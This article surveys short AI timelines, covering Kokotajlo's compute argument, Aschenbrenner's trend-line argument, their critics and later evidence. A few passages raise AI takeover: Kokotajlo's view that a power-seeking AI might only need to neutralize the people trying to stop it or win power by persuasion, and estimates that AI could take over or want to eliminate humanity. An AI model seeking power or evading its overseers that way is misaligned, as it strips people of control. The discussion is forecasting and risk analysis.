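# Short AI timelines: Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and the case for AGI this decade

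## What "short timelines" means

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a given milestone. People with short timelines think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, will probably arrive within a few years, usually before 2030. For example, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, having said three to five earlier in the year. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, works that out as roughly 2028 or 2029.

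The two best-known arguments for the view come from Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Kokotajlo trained as a philosopher, was writing about AI forecasting by 2020, and later worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. After leaving, he founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*.

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking, while he said it was for asking outside experts about a safety document. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then founded an investment fund for AGI and published *Situational Awareness*, 165 pages on where he thought AI was heading.

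### Computation and probability

Both men argue from the amount of computation used to train an AI system. This is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Training takes so many that forecasters count them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so twelve are a factor of a trillion. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly two OOMs more than GPT-3, according to figures from a commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*.

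Researchers also keep finding better algorithms, so the same number of operations produces a better model than it used to. Effective compute accounts for this by measuring how much computation older methods would have needed for the same result. If a new method reaches GPT-4's level with a tenth of the operations, then 10^25 FLOP of training with that method counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, a gain of one order of magnitude from the algorithm alone.

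A proper forecast of AGI's arrival is a probability distribution over the years in which it might happen. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, and the mode is the single most likely year. The two often differ in AI forecasts because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive very late, which gives the distribution a long right tail.

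The philosopher Toby Ord uses Kokotajlo's own numbers to show this (Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*). In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves a 10% probability on either side, ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord objects that almost everyone would take "four years" to mean three to five. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier.

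### Time until what

These timelines don't give a usable date until someone defines AGI. In *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Constantin (2026) reports that the new institute, which publishes essays on AGI, defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and that Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, thinks it premature to declare AGI achieved. But Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that the AI of the day already qualified. Hassabis would test for AGI by training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The forecasting company FutureSearch tracks several forecasters against one shared definition, but admits that applying it to some of them is a bit of a stretch.

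*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists half a dozen things that people may be forecasting when they give a timeline. Most timelines use one of four kinds of endpoint.

- A stated ability. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, means by AGI an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The clock stops when such a system exists, even if nobody has lost a job to it.
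- Automated AI research. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, which its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines, is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher is further along: with it, a lab would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. Forecasters care about this endpoint because AI that improves AI might set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability that would bring everything else forward.
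- Economic effect. Transformative AI is AI that brings a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra put a number on it: software that would make the world economy's growth rate ten times faster if people used it wherever it paid.
- The point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change how things turn out.

Kokotajlo has long thought that the last of these is the one to plan around. His December 2020 post *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argued that it could easily come years before any jump in economic growth. Speeding up the whole economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, while an AI that wanted power might only have to neutralize the few people trying to stop it. He drew a parallel with European expansion, in which European powers ruled most of the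 Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth picked up only around 1850. He did not think the parallel proved much, and he allowed that growth might come first. Still, the example does show why a date for one endpoint is a poor guide to the date of another.

In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and economic growth accelerates sharply around the same time or shortly after. An engineer who says "2031" and an economist who says "the late 2030s" could agree on this scenario but be dating different events in it.

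Vagueness also makes forecasts hard to score. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. To check this prediction, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposed a test: near-complete automation of AI research, of remote scientific work in most fields, and of most remote white-collar jobs. The prediction would fail if AI clearly could do none of these by the start of July 2027. The post, from late 2025, put the chance of such AI by early 2027 at about 6%, but considered it more likely than not within ten years.

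### Legg and the panel

In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) seem to contradict his estimate directly. When the institute polled its panel between April 20 and May 11, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events.

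Much of the gap comes from the forecasts using different milestones. AI could reach Legg's in 2027 and still fall short of the panel's for a long time. Legg's minimal AGI, as The Decoder summarizes it, is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The panel's milestone is a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Falling short in a single occupation would be enough to miss it. The panelists were forecasting the year in which more than half of them would agree that such a system exists, so slow recognition would also make the date later.

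The panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panelist considered 80% likely. Their median date of 2050 therefore implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by then (half of 80%). For an even chance overall, the conditional probability would have to reach 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), which falls between their median of 2050 and their 75% mark of 2065. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but the unconditional date is clearly later than 2050.

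Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Legg expects "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to produce new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow in the early 2030s. Full AGI is about as demanding as the panel's milestone, at least in ability, yet the experts gave that milestone only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that AGI comes this century.

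Recent evidence on this somewhat favors Legg. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, experts less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. The panel also guessed how long a software task, in human working time, AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the poll closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models. Still, being right about software tasks over a year or two doesn't mean being right about every occupation.

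### How short is short

The phrase came into use on two web forums: LessWrong, where people discuss rationality and AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Early on, it could refer to a much weaker claim than it does now. *Thoughts on short timelines*, a post from late 2018, disputed the claim that AGI had even a 10% chance of arriving within ten years.

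A few years later the word usually described a median. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked for figures in *What are the numbers in mind for the super short AGI* and got a low end of about five years and a median of ten to twenty. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member whom Ord cites, remembers the same range from before ChatGPT, when "long" meant no sign of AGI in the next 30 years. So around 2021, a forecaster who expected AGI in 2030 or 2040 had short timelines. Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050. In 2022 she wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong, and that hers had shortened too.

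By 2025, "short" meant 2027 or 2028. That January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ord's example of long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. The predicted dates moved earlier, whereas they would have moved later if everyone had kept saying "ten to twenty years". As a result, someone who has predicted 2035 since 2021 used to have short timelines but no longer does.

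Suppose this person also gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027. Alexander's actual forecast is close to this, with 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He does not have short timelines, since he thinks AGI before 2030 is less likely than not. But a 25% chance that soon is high enough to act on, and he may want much the same preparations as someone whose median is 2029. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, rejects any plan that assumes more time than that, as well as any plan that fails if things take longer. Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, suspects that much of the disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. One person says transformative AI could arrive in a few years, another says ten or twenty years is more likely, and on Ord's numbers both are right.

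### What a date leaves open

A forecast date for AGI leaves open how fast the world changes afterward, which forecasters call "takeoff". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A person can expect AGI in 2028 and then a decade of gradual adoption, or AGI in 2060 and upheaval within months. But if AI speeds up AI research, later milestones come sooner, so a date for superhuman AI depends partly on takeoff, even where a date for the Automated Coder hardly does.

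Someone can expect AGI soon without predicting disaster. Hassabis wants to use AGI for physics first and sees no insurmountable obstacle to curing cancer. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity, given companies' current safety efforts. Concern about existential risk also doesn't depend on an early date. *Views on when AGI comes* combines a long-tailed forecast with a strategy for reducing that risk.

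People who expect AGI soon don't necessarily want it soon, though outsiders sometimes assume they do. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that he is calling for a pause. Aschenbrenner, who expected similarly fast progress when he wrote, called for a new Manhattan Project to build AGI. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US argues that a pause is justified under a wide range of dates.

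People this far apart form only a loose camp. They share a forecast and the belief that it is unsafe to count on having more than a few years. The grouping is also partly social. Matthew Barnett had offered to bet against people with short timelines, and others came to see him as "a long AI timelines guy". After changing his mind, he wrote *Updating my AI timelines* partly to correct this. Members of the camp reached their forecast through different arguments. Kokotajlo started from how much computation would be enough and Aschenbrenner from how fast the trend lines were rising, and it is possible to accept either argument and reject the other.

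## Kokotajlo's argument from computing power

In March 2021, Kokotajlo published *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* on LessWrong. He imagined what people could have built with 2020's AI methods and a trillion times more computation. He thought the result would almost certainly be transformative, and concluded that anyone who agreed should expect transformative AI sooner than Cotra did.

The argument draws on the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger neural networks trained with more data and computation will reach general intelligence without fundamentally new ideas. Its best-known statement is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. In the strong version, once researchers have found an architecture that scales, they need only train larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of the training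 tasks.

The main evidence at the time was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, data and computation grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by about 11%. But nobody knew how low the loss would have to be before a model could do a scientist's job, so nobody could predict from the curve alone when AGI would arrive.

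### From a guess about computation to a date

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" based its predicted date on an estimate of how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts. Earlier forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil had compared computers with the number of operations the brain performs each second.

Ajeya Cotra started by estimating the computation needed to train transformative AI with only the ideas of 2020. She used several estimates, which she called anchors. Some were based on the human brain and varied with whether an AI would have to learn to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead. The most demanding was based on the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the whole of evolution. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, most with nervous systems about as small as a nematode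 worm's, and that together they performed about 10^25 FLOP every second, or roughly 10^41 FLOP over a billion years. She weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution. Kokotajlo measured her chart with a ruler and found that about half the probability lay below 10^35 FLOP, some 12 orders of magnitude above the 3 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Cotra then projected how fast the industry would close that gap. As Kokotajlo summarized it, she expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, better algorithms to help about as much, and higher spending to provide a one-time gain of up to 5 OOMs. By 2050, twelve halvings in price would contribute 3.6 OOMs. Algorithms would add another 3.6 and spending 5, for a total of about 12, which is why a requirement of 10^35 FLOP leads to a median near 2050.

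### A trillion times more computation

In Kokotajlo's hypothetical, computers magically become 12 orders of magnitude faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have until the end of 2020 to use them, with no better ideas than they really had. Kokotajlo sketched five projects they might try.

OmegaStar is a giant version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar had about 10^8 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), a tenth as many as a honeybee has synapses, and took about 10^23 FLOP to train. OmegaStar would be 7 OOMs larger, about the size of a human brain. Kokotajlo estimated that it would match AlphaStar at StarCraft after at most 10^30 FLOP of training. Its developers could then use the same amount of compute to train it on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam online store. He put the total for this at 10^34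 FLOP, though 30,000 times 10^30 is 3 × 10^34, which is still within the compute budget. The remaining compute would be used to train it on predicting the internet's text, images and video, and on conversations with billions of people.

Amp(GPT-7) begins with a language model of 10^17 parameters, trained on text, audio and video using about 10^34 FLOP. Kokotajlo extrapolated the scaling laws and expected its loss to be about a quarter of GPT-3's. Users would write a library of functions for it, such as one that splits a vague question into concrete ones, and combine the functions into "bureaucracies" that make plans, hand out subtasks and leave themselves notes. Developers would run 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million function calls each, copy the best, and repeat for 50,000 generations.

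He estimated that that last stage would take 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP, but a commenter found two problems with the calculation. Running a model takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of one), but Kokotajlo had used 6. He had also allowed only one token per call, which is far too few. At 1,000 tokens per call, the stage would take 5 × 10^37 FLOP, 500 times the whole budget, so the developers would have to do much less breeding.

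The other three projects rely less on today's kind of AI.

- Crystal Nights evolves intelligent creatures in a virtual world. On Cotra's figures, repeating evolution would cost a million times the budget. Kokotajlo hoped to save that much by starting with large-brained animals, making big brains cheap to maintain and rewarding intelligence directly.
- Skunkworks uses far more detailed engineering simulations and searches through thousands of variations on each design. He wasn't sure that this would be a big deal.
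- Neuromorph builds a simulated brain from a scan, fills in the unknown details at random within biological limits, and runs it for a simulated year. The budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 such brains.

Kokotajlo thought that all five would probably produce something transformative within five years. Going only by his own reasoning, he was 99% sure that at least something would. He cut this to 90% to allow for unknowns and for other people's judgment. The argument then runs as follows:

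1. With 2020's ideas and 12 more OOMs, transformative AI would very probably appear.
2. So training it with those ideas very probably takes less than 10^35 FLOP.
3. Cotra's distribution puts only about 50% of the probability below that mark.
4. So, all else equal, transformative AI will probably come sooner than she forecast.

He worked out how much sooner for someone who answers 80%. He scaled up the part of Cotra's distribution below 10^35 FLOP until it held 80% of the probability, which multiplies every percentage there by 1.6. Her 30% chance by a little after 2040 becomes 48%, so the median moves from about 2050 to about 2040. He considered this conservative, because it leaves an implausibly sharp drop in the distribution at exactly 10^35. He later recalled that when he put his own values into her spreadsheet, the median came out at around 2030.

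### Would 12 OOMs be enough?

The most prominent criticism of the examples came from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, whose comment on the post won a prize in LessWrong's *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*. He liked that Kokotajlo had reversed the usual question. People normally pick a technology and ask how much computation it needs, which hides the possibility that the same computation could produce something better. But he complained that Kokotajlo describes only the inputs to the five projects. Skunkworks uses 6 OOMs for simulation and 6 for search, but the post leaves out what anyone would discover that way. With GPT-3's budget, he noted, someone could already have bred about 1,600 small bureaucracies for 1,600 generations. Nobody knew whether that was too little, or whether 50,000 would be enough.

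Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He said he could have argued from scaling trends but had lacked the time, and was uneasy about publishing designs for AGI, which was one reason he had chosen 12 OOMs over 6. This is a reasonable excuse, but the 90% still depends mostly on whether a reader finds the projects as impressive as he did. To his surprise, most people who answered his poll did, though he later met several people who put the chance below 80%.

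Some readers objected to particular projects. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why nobody had managed Neuromorph with the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A comparable search would cost about $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah answered that even if they were a hundred times harder, the search would cost $300. Kokotajlo still gave Neuromorph better than even odds, but admitted that he hadn't read enough about worms to be sure. He mostly agreed with an aerospace engineer who objected to Skunkworks because simulations often lack good experimental data, for example on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity.

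He also listed ways 12 OOMs could fall short, starting with a break in the scaling laws. He put the chance that they level off within 6 OOMs at perhaps 20%, in which case Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar would probably fail. The other three projects would survive, but Shah and the engineer had just weakened the case for two of them, and the third, Crystal Nights, needs a million-fold reduction in compute before it fits within the 12 OOMs. The five projects are therefore weaker backups for one another than they look, and the argument depends mostly on the scaling hypothesis.

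Even if scaling continues, OmegaStar's training games may be too short. A commenter on a later review pointed out that they last thousands of steps, while taking over the world might require planning over billions, in a much messier environment. Correcting for this would move the computing requirement back toward Cotra's estimate. But Kokotajlo expected an AI to learn much of its long-range planning from many shorter games. He also thought it could gain power by persuading people, as politicians do, without controlling a robot.

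### From "enough" to "soon"

Shimi, Collman and Perret wrote the later review, *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). All three found the projects worrying, but they objected that Kokotajlo never showed that anyone could get 12 OOMs more compute in a short time. Without that, they saw no reason to expect AGI soon. A reader might even expect AGI later than before if the most convincing route needs computation that nobody will have for decades.

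Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect 12 OOMs anytime soon either, which was why his hypothetical had involved magic. He was using it to draw conclusions about smaller increases. Someone who raises their probability that 12 OOMs would be enough from 50% to 80% has to move 30 percentage points from above 12 OOMs to below. Unless all of that probability goes just below 12, some of it falls between 0 and 6, a range the industry could cross within years.

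One reviewer objected that learning a trillion dollars would buy something is no reason to think a million would. Kokotajlo answered with an analogy about a person who has no idea whether a local bridge will take a hundred tons of steel or a billion, and then learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000. The person can now rule out the high guesses, which makes all the low ones more likely, including a hundred tons.

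That holds only if the new evidence affects all the remaining guesses equally, as another participant showed with two coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a 3 and raises the chance of a 2 from 25% to 50%, but the chance of a 1 stays at 50%. In the same way, evidence that plain scaling works by 12 OOMs might not change the chance that some surprise makes 4 OOMs enough.

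This is correct, so the probability assigned to the low OOMs needs separate support. The projects provide little, and Kokotajlo conceded that his figures for Crystal Nights count against a version with only 6 OOMs. His better argument was about overconfidence. Someone who gives 80% by 12 OOMs but only 20% by 6 must put 60 percentage points on the six OOMs between, and then almost nothing on the 13th. Nobody in 2021 knew enough to be that precise. He thought someone at 80% by 12 should have at least 50% by 9 and perhaps 25% by 6.

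The table illustrates how much the spread matters. Its starting point is GPT-3 in mid-2020, and each date is when there is an even chance that effective compute has reached the requirement. The dates come from simple made-up distributions, not from Kokotajlo or Cotra.

| Probability within 12 OOMs | OOMs for an even chance | Date at 1 OOM a year | Date at half an OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, spread evenly | 7.5 | 2028 | 2035 |
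| 80%, all in the last four OOMs | 10.5 | 2031 | 2041 |
| 50%, spread in any way | 12 | 2032 | 2044 |

Even if 12 OOMs would be enough, concluding that AGI will come soon takes two more premises, one about how the probability is spread across those OOMs and one about how fast effective compute grows. The growth rate matters more. At one OOM a year, even Cotra's 50% gives an earlier date than the most favorable spread does at half an OOM a year.

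Kokotajlo had paid less attention to speed. He calculated that a full continuation of Moore's law, the historical fall in the price of computing, would bring Cotra's median forward only to about 2045, and he mostly deferred to her on the other trends. But he expected spending to rise faster than she did, and was confident that if 6 OOMs were enough, transformative AI would come by 2030. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more cautious about how much computing was needed, giving a 65% chance that 12 OOMs would be enough and a 25% chance that 6 would. Kokotajlo took this to imply an even chance that about 10 OOMs would be enough, entered that in a newer forecasting model, and got 2033.

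### What has happened since

According to Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's forecast was most wrong about how fast algorithms would improve. She was close on spending and the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Her main source was one paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed even slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't optimize for it directly. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this image recognition task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

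According to Alexander, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in Cotra's model. That is one OOM a year against a little over half an OOM, close to the two speeds in the table. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* uses data from the same research group and gives 12-fold growth against an expected 2.5-fold. The expected figures here come partly from Tom Davidson, who in 2023 extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research and got a median of 2043. With the observed growth rates, Davidson's version gives 2030.

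These corrections bring Cotra's forecast much closer to Kokotajlo's, but they don't show that he was right about the computing requirement, which was the part he had disputed. Cotra's estimate of that requirement may also have had faults. She judged that AI in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most such comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later, so they hardly measured the state of AI in 2020.

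The industry has used about a quarter of the 12 OOMs in raw computation. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 3.2 OOMs above GPT-3. Companies rarely publish these figures, and if the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports has continued through 2026, the largest runs are now nearer 4.5 OOMs above GPT-3. But size alone is a poor guide to ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

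Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that better methods and data reduce the compute needed to develop a given model by a factor of about three each year. Over six and a half years, that adds about 3 OOMs. Effective compute is therefore between 6 and 8 OOMs above GPT-3, just over halfway to 12.

No change on the scale of the industrial revolution has followed so far. Ignoring any delay between the arrival of a system able to cause one and its visible effects, the lower OOMs are now ruled out. Removing them from the table's first row and rescaling the rest moves the even-chance date from 2028 to about 2031. The second row, which never gave them any probability, now gives 2030 or 2031. The disagreement about low OOMs, which took up so much of the 2021 exchange, therefore has almost no effect on the date now. The growth rate of effective compute still affects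 it a good deal. If that rate fell to half an OOM a year from now on, the two rows would give dates between 2033 and 2036.

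## Aschenbrenner's argument from trend lines, and the charge of naive extrapolation

Kokotajlo asked how much computation would be enough for transformative AI. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner avoided that question by comparing the four years before GPT-4 with the four years after it. The first period had brought a large and visible gain in ability. He argued that if the second brought a similar increase in effective compute, it should bring a similar gain in ability, which could take AI to the level of an expert.

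He used school ages to describe the first gain. GPT-2, in 2019, was like a preschooler and could string together a few plausible sentences but barely count to five. GPT-3, in 2020, was like an elementary schooler. GPT-4, in 2023, was like a smart high schooler, able to write and debug code and to beat most high schoolers on the SAT. On this scale, another jump of that size would take models past PhD level.

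### Counting the OOMs

GPT-4's training took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2's, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Algorithms had been improving by about half an OOM a year, but Aschenbrenner credited them with only 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, partly because GPT-3 was little more than a bigger GPT-2. He thought computing power would very likely grow by another 2 OOMs by the end of 2027, which would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He considered a third OOM plausible, with a cluster costing $100 billion or more.

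| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (total) | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | Raw text predictor to chatbot | Chatbot to agent |

His best guess of 5 OOMs is a little higher than his trend lines give. Computing power and algorithms each add half an OOM a year, which makes 4 OOMs in four years, less than the smallest estimate of the first jump. Reaching 5 in four years requires the $100 billion cluster. However, his "four years" are almost five, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and over that time the trends alone give 4.8. So 5 is a reasonable estimate, but the second jump takes about nine months longer than the first. With 5 more OOMs, a lab in 2027 could train GPT-4's equal in about a minute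 if the original took three months.

The last row of the table, "unhobbling", has no numbers. Aschenbrenner uses the word for changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has. Until shortly before he wrote, people had models answer math problems immediately. Letting them work step by step improved their math results as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute. On a set of tasks from METR, the score of the same underlying GPT-4 rose from 5% to nearly 40% as developers improved its later training and gave it tools.

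He expected three more changes of this kind by 2027. Models would get the background knowledge that a new employee picks up in the first month, learn to use a computer as people do, and think for much longer. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would be like several months. In the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play could replace 1 OOM of training. If language models allowed a similar trade, 4 OOMs more thinking would be equivalent to about 3 OOMs of training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With these changes, a model would become a "drop-in remote worker" that could work alone on a project for weeks.

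### Two claims and an addendum

Aschenbrenner used "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do his or his friends' jobs as AI researchers or engineers. He accepted that robotics might take longer and that regulation might keep AI out of medicine and law for a while. But he thought automating AI research was enough, because the automated researchers would then solve the rest.

Aschenbrenner stated his conclusion at two strengths. At the start of the chapter he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and near the end he wrote, "We are on course for AGI by 2027." Someone who gives it a one-in-four chance could accept the first claim but not the second, and Aschenbrenner gave no probability to show which he meant. His evidence supports the weaker claim much better. Straight after the stronger one, he wrote that "the error bars are large". He acknowledged that training data could run out, unhobbling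 could stop at expert chatbots, or the trends could break, and that a breakthrough could bring AGI sooner.

In an addendum titled "It's this decade or bust", he explains why he gives these years so much weight. He used to think it was a mistake to single out this decade, but changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty should be spread over OOMs of effective compute, and that the industry was getting through those unusually fast. He expected more than ten in the 2020s, whereas Moore's law at its best had provided 1 to 1.5 per decade.

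That pace can't last. A company can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending $100 billion, but another increase of that size would cost more than the world economy produces. Chip designers can specialize their chips for AI only once, and most of the talented people who could work on algorithms will soon be doing so. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, but runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and companies will probably reach that length around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips.

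Suppose someone thinks each additional OOM has a 5% chance of producing AGI. At one OOM a year, the chance is 5% a year, and if growth later slows to a quarter of an OOM a year, the chance falls to 1.25% a year. This person's most likely year for AGI is in the 2020s, even though the 5 OOMs to the end of 2027 give only a 25% chance. Aschenbrenner accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the median. His reasoning also implies that people with short timelines should expect a long wait if AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s.

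### School ages and unhobbling

Trent Kannegieter, a lawyer-to-be who had worked at a machine learning company, wrote one of the more detailed replies for the website Lawfare. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected first to comparing AI models to students at different stages of school, a comparison Aschenbrenner himself had called "difficult and flawed". GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which most high schoolers can't do, but it couldn't be trusted, as they can, not to invent court cases for a legal brief. A single scale from preschool to PhD hides such differences.

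Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on comparing models to humans of different ages, because test scores show the same rapid progress. In 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems in MATH, a set of high school competition questions. Professional forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but models reached 50% by then and passed 90% by 2024. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best model in mid-2024 scored about 60%, and Aschenbrenner expected models to master the test within another generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports a score of 94.3% for one of Google's models, well above the 80% or so that PhDs get in their own fields. But exams don't test everything a job requires. *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), by a newsletter writer who reread the essay with friends, found that models had clearly overtaken many college graduates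 at homework and exams but mostly failed at tasks on the open internet. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

Gains from unhobbling can't be measured in the same unit as computation. Aschenbrenner admitted this, guessed that the gains were roughly as large as those from computing power, and left them out of his totals. A method that helps as much as a tenfold increase in computation on math may not help at all on another task, so there is no general figure to add. Kannegieter also doubted that tools would help much, since a model with internet access still has to distinguish reliable pages from unreliable ones.

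Unhobbling turned out to matter more than the gains Aschenbrenner could count in OOMs. The newsletter writer found GPT-4.5, OpenAI's next big base model, underwhelming, but considered o3, which reasons at length before answering, a leap at least as big as that from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's description of models that think for longer was one of his best predictions, made three months before OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in September 2024. *Retrospective Book Review* asks whether he would be vindicated if the whole jump to 2027 came from unhobbling. He would be right about the outcome, but counting OOMs would have done little to predict it.

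Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. Progress sped up a great deal with no matching change in the growth of training computation, which was supposed to predict it. The unexpected speedup was in Aschenbrenner's favor, but it still means that the gain in ability from each OOM isn't fixed.

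### The data limit

Language models learn mostly from text on the internet, and the supply is limited. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, has over 100 trillion, but removing duplicates leaves about 30 trillion. Developers can reuse text, but after about 16 passes further repetition soon adds nothing. Aschenbrenner, who gave all these figures himself, thought progress would plateau without a new method and saw "a very real chance things stall out".

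He expected the labs to find such a method. Training a model on a math textbook resembles skimming it, whereas a student stops to think, talks it over with friends and retries the exercises until the answers are right. A model whose training included some of this practice should learn more from the same text. His precedent was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which began by imitating human experts and then surpassed them by playing millions of games against itself.

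Kannegieter replied that this was only faith that researchers would find a solution. Most tasks have no measure of success as clear as winning a game of Go. A lot of expertise has never been written down, and nobody knew how to make artificial data that represented the real world.

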